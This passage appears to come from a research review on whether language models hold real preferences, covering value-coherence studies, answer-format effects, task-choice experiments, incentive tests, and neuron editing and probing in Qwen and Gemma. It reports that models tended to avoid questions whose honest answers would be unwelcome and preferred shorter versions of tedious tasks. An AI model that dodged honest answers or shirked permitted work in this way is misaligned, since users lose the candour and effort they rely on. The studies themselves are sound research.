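The function Φ turns the scaled difference in value into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. If one set of values predicts most of a model's choices, the choices are coherent.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that go beyond repeating biases from training.

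Coherence alone can't support the part about training. If a language model always picked the option whose name was more common in its corpus, its choices would reflect only word frequency. They would still never form a cycle, because counts can't, and the Thurstonian model would fit them almost perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data explains why the values of larger models resemble one another.

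Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that many measured preferences are products of the test. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, for example by reversing the answer scale. This often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In another test, the models rated cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results for three of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues treat this request as a superficial change, but it could legitimately change a judgement, so the reversed scale is better evidence of instability.

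The two groups disagree most directly about GPT-4o, now an old model. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

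Both results could come from the same distribution. Suppose GPT-4o gives the neutral answer a probability of 99.8%, Japan 0.15% and the United States 0.05%. It will almost always give the neutral answer when all three are available. If the researcher removes the neutral answer and the other two keep their ratio, GPT-4o will choose Japan 75% of the time. The forced choice then reveals a real difference in probability, but that difference would hardly ever affect an answer when the model can decline to choose.

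The neutral answer doesn't prove indifference either, since GPT-4o may have learned in post-training not to rank nationalities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol for questions about values that offers both "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide", which at least separates indifference from a choice that depends on the situation. Khan and colleagues don't consider such tests fundamentally invalid and accept that preferences may be stable in narrow cases.

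### Choosing between tasks

Tasks allow a more direct test than imagined outcomes, because a model can carry them out. In one small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two tasks at a time from a list of twelve, which included writing a poem, planning the sabotage of nuclear plants and doing nothing. They answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. The choices were converted into ratings, with "do nothing" at zero.

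Each task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, but its size often differed considerably. Five of the twelve tasks were plainly harmful, so the stable signs may mostly show that both models had learned to avoid harm. The sizes would be better evidence of finer preferences, but they were unstable.

The same experiment offered sequences of two tasks. The ratings of the sequences roughly followed the sum of the two tasks' separate ratings, as one would expect if each task had a fixed value. The exception was Haiku, which rated many single tasks above doing nothing but rated sequences of those same tasks below it.

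In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to start on the work they chose, whereas the models above only had to name a task. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and one twice as long, such as sorting 40 words or 80. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When output length was the same, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models.

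In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

Nearly all the models also favoured what Wang and colleagues call leisure questions. The researchers let models write freely, then wrote questions that would lead to similar texts. The questions therefore prompt the kind of text that models already tend to produce, so this result may be the same uneven distribution measured a second time.

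More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. For choices between professional tasks, the trend was no longer clear once Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position effects.

They describe many of the preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives do not explain them. But they tested no base models, so they could not check which preferences were present before post-training. A dislike of tedious work could come from pretraining, since people often write about avoiding repetitive tasks. It would then be a generalisation from the training data, even though no developer had rewarded it.

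### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a ranking reflects a guiding state, a model might work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. Each model first chose between outcomes in four areas, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the rest, so the preferences were highly coherent.

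The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of texts without knowing which version each text came from.

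| Comparison | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Explicit request for effort against no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The top row shows no clear incentive effect. The results for effort show that the models could write better texts and that the judges could recognise them. A promised outcome could also affect quality, since the texts got worse when winning would fund something harmful. However, the models' own rankings made no detectable difference.

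Three of the four areas concerned lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually good. The sponsor was also fictional. A preference might affect a model's decisions more than the quality of its writing, and Zhou and Ackerman cite some evidence for this. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' measured preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

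### How an edit turned 17 into 15

Researchers can also look for the computation behind a choice. Huang and Liu did this for number choices in Qwen3-4B by changing a single neuron, one of the many values that each layer calculates. They compared requests with different ranges, such as 1 to 30 and 1 to 40, and looked for neurons whose activity changed with the range and affected the answer. They then set each of the 20 best candidates to zero.

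The neuron they selected is in layer 29 (layers are numbered 0 to 35). When they set it to zero in newly worded requests for a number from 1 to 40, the share of answers that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%. Setting any one of 100 random neurons to zero had a far smaller effect.

A detailed study of the mechanism used the request "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." The unedited model gave 17 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%. Adding a fixed amount to the neuron just before the answer changed these to 49% and 51%, making 15 the most likely answer.

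Both answers begin with the token 1, and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that token. The edit's influence on the second digit therefore had to pass through the cache, where the model stores results from earlier tokens for later use. They traced it in three steps:

1. They copied parts of the cache between the edited and unedited runs. The parts for layers 32 and 33 together carried about 68% of the edit's effect on the log-odds of 7 over 5.
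2. They examined the attention heads, the components that read the cache. One head in layer 33 had the largest measured effect, but swapping the other 31 heads in that layer together was also enough to bring back 17.
3. They compared what happened afterwards. The single head and the other 31 made almost the same immediate contribution to the log-odds, but the single head's final effect was about 4.5 times as large. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers held part of the last two layers' output fixed.

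This explains part of how the edit changed the answer, but Huang and Liu do not claim to have found the complete circuit. They chose the request because 17 and 15 were nearly tied. The log-odds between them were 0.39, compared with a median of 19.8 across the 18 wordings in that experiment. With another wording, 7 led 5 by 10.9 after the first digit. A slightly larger edit reduced this lead by only 0.36, and the answer stayed 17.

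Huang and Liu also tested whether the neuron explains natural differences between answers. They copied its value between ordinary requests and requests for a uniformly random number. On average, the answers moved less than 2% of the way towards the other request's distribution. The neuron can change the model's choice, but it accounts for little of the difference that the instruction normally makes.

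Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, warn more generally that steering can push a model's internal numbers far outside their usual range, where the effects may not reflect the model's normal computation. They instead copy values that occur naturally. They put a value into an input that lacks the behaviour to test whether the value is enough to produce it, and remove the value from an input that shows the behaviour to test how much the model relies on it.

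### Directions that track task choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general representation of preference. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between thousands of tasks and gave each task a rating. They then trained a probe to predict these ratings from a model's internal numbers as it read a single task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

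Such a probe might only detect types of task that the model often chooses, such as mathematics. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe scored harmless answers above harmful ones without this instruction, but the order reversed when it was added. The order did not reverse for a comparison probe that used a separate text-encoding model, so the text alone probably doesn't explain the change.

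They also steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other. Depending on the sign and strength, the model chose the steered task between about 1% and 99% of the time. A random direction had no effect. The probe's direction did not produce a comparable change in Qwen.

This result comes closest so far to showing a guiding state, because one direction predicts and changes choices across many tasks and several characters. But the model didn't have to give anything up to get what it chose, and the direction also separated true statements from false ones. The direction may track something broader than preference, such as what the current character is likely to write.

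### What a mechanism leaves open

A probe or a successful edit helps explain how a model produces a choice, but it doesn't show how training created the preference. Frequency, generalisation and tuning all act by changing the model's weights. Suppose three models each answer 17 in 80% of cases when asked to pick a number from the same range. The first model's pretraining data often had 17 after similar requests. The second model's data had no such requests for this range, but the model learned from other ranges that people tend to pick odd numbers away from the ends. The third learned the answer from examples in SFT. In all three, a researcher might find a neuron that can be edited to change the answer from 17 to 15.

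Huang and Liu don't establish where the natural preference for 17 comes from. Yang and colleagues steer the order of binomials, but they don't establish where the original order preference comes from either. Ansari's comparison of base and tuned models provides more evidence about the origin of number preferences, although it doesn't identify the mechanism.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by repeating a probe or an edit at several checkpoints, but a successful probe on a base model would not by itself show that the preference existed before post-training. In preliminary results from the task-choice project, a probe on Gemma's base version predicted the tuned model's ratings for unfamiliar topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the tuned version. A separate text-encoding model did almost as well as the base version, so the base model may only have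 represented what the tasks were about.

A stronger test would be to train two models, one with the suspected examples and one without. If both favoured 17 and the same kind of edit changed their answers, the examples could not be necessary for the preference or the mechanism.
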